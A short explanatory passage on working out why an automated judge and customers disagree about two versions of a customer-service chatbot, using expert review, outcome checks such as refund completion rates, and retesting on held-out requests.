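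If the experts mostly side with customers, the judge is wrong. If they side with the judge, customers either missed something or wanted something else. To find out which, the team can show new customers the same replies along with the fact the experts relied on, such as "this reply quotes the wrong refund deadline". If the new customers prefer C, the original customers missed the error. If they still prefer B, they care more about something else, perhaps a shorter or friendlier reply.

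Checked outcomes can settle cases that don't depend on taste. If C completed 90% of refunds and B 80%, that difference supports the judge's preference for C, and customers may not have seen it when they voted, as with the unchanged T-shirt order in the customer-service study. If both completed the same share, the judge's higher ranking of C needs another justification. The team should read a sample of the failed runs before relying on these figures, since a faulty check can also favour one version.

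If customers knew the outcome and still preferred B, and the team wants the judge to predict their choice, the team can add the quality those customers care about to the judge's instructions. It should then rerun the comparison on requests it didn't use to write those instructions and check whether C's lift has shrunk.
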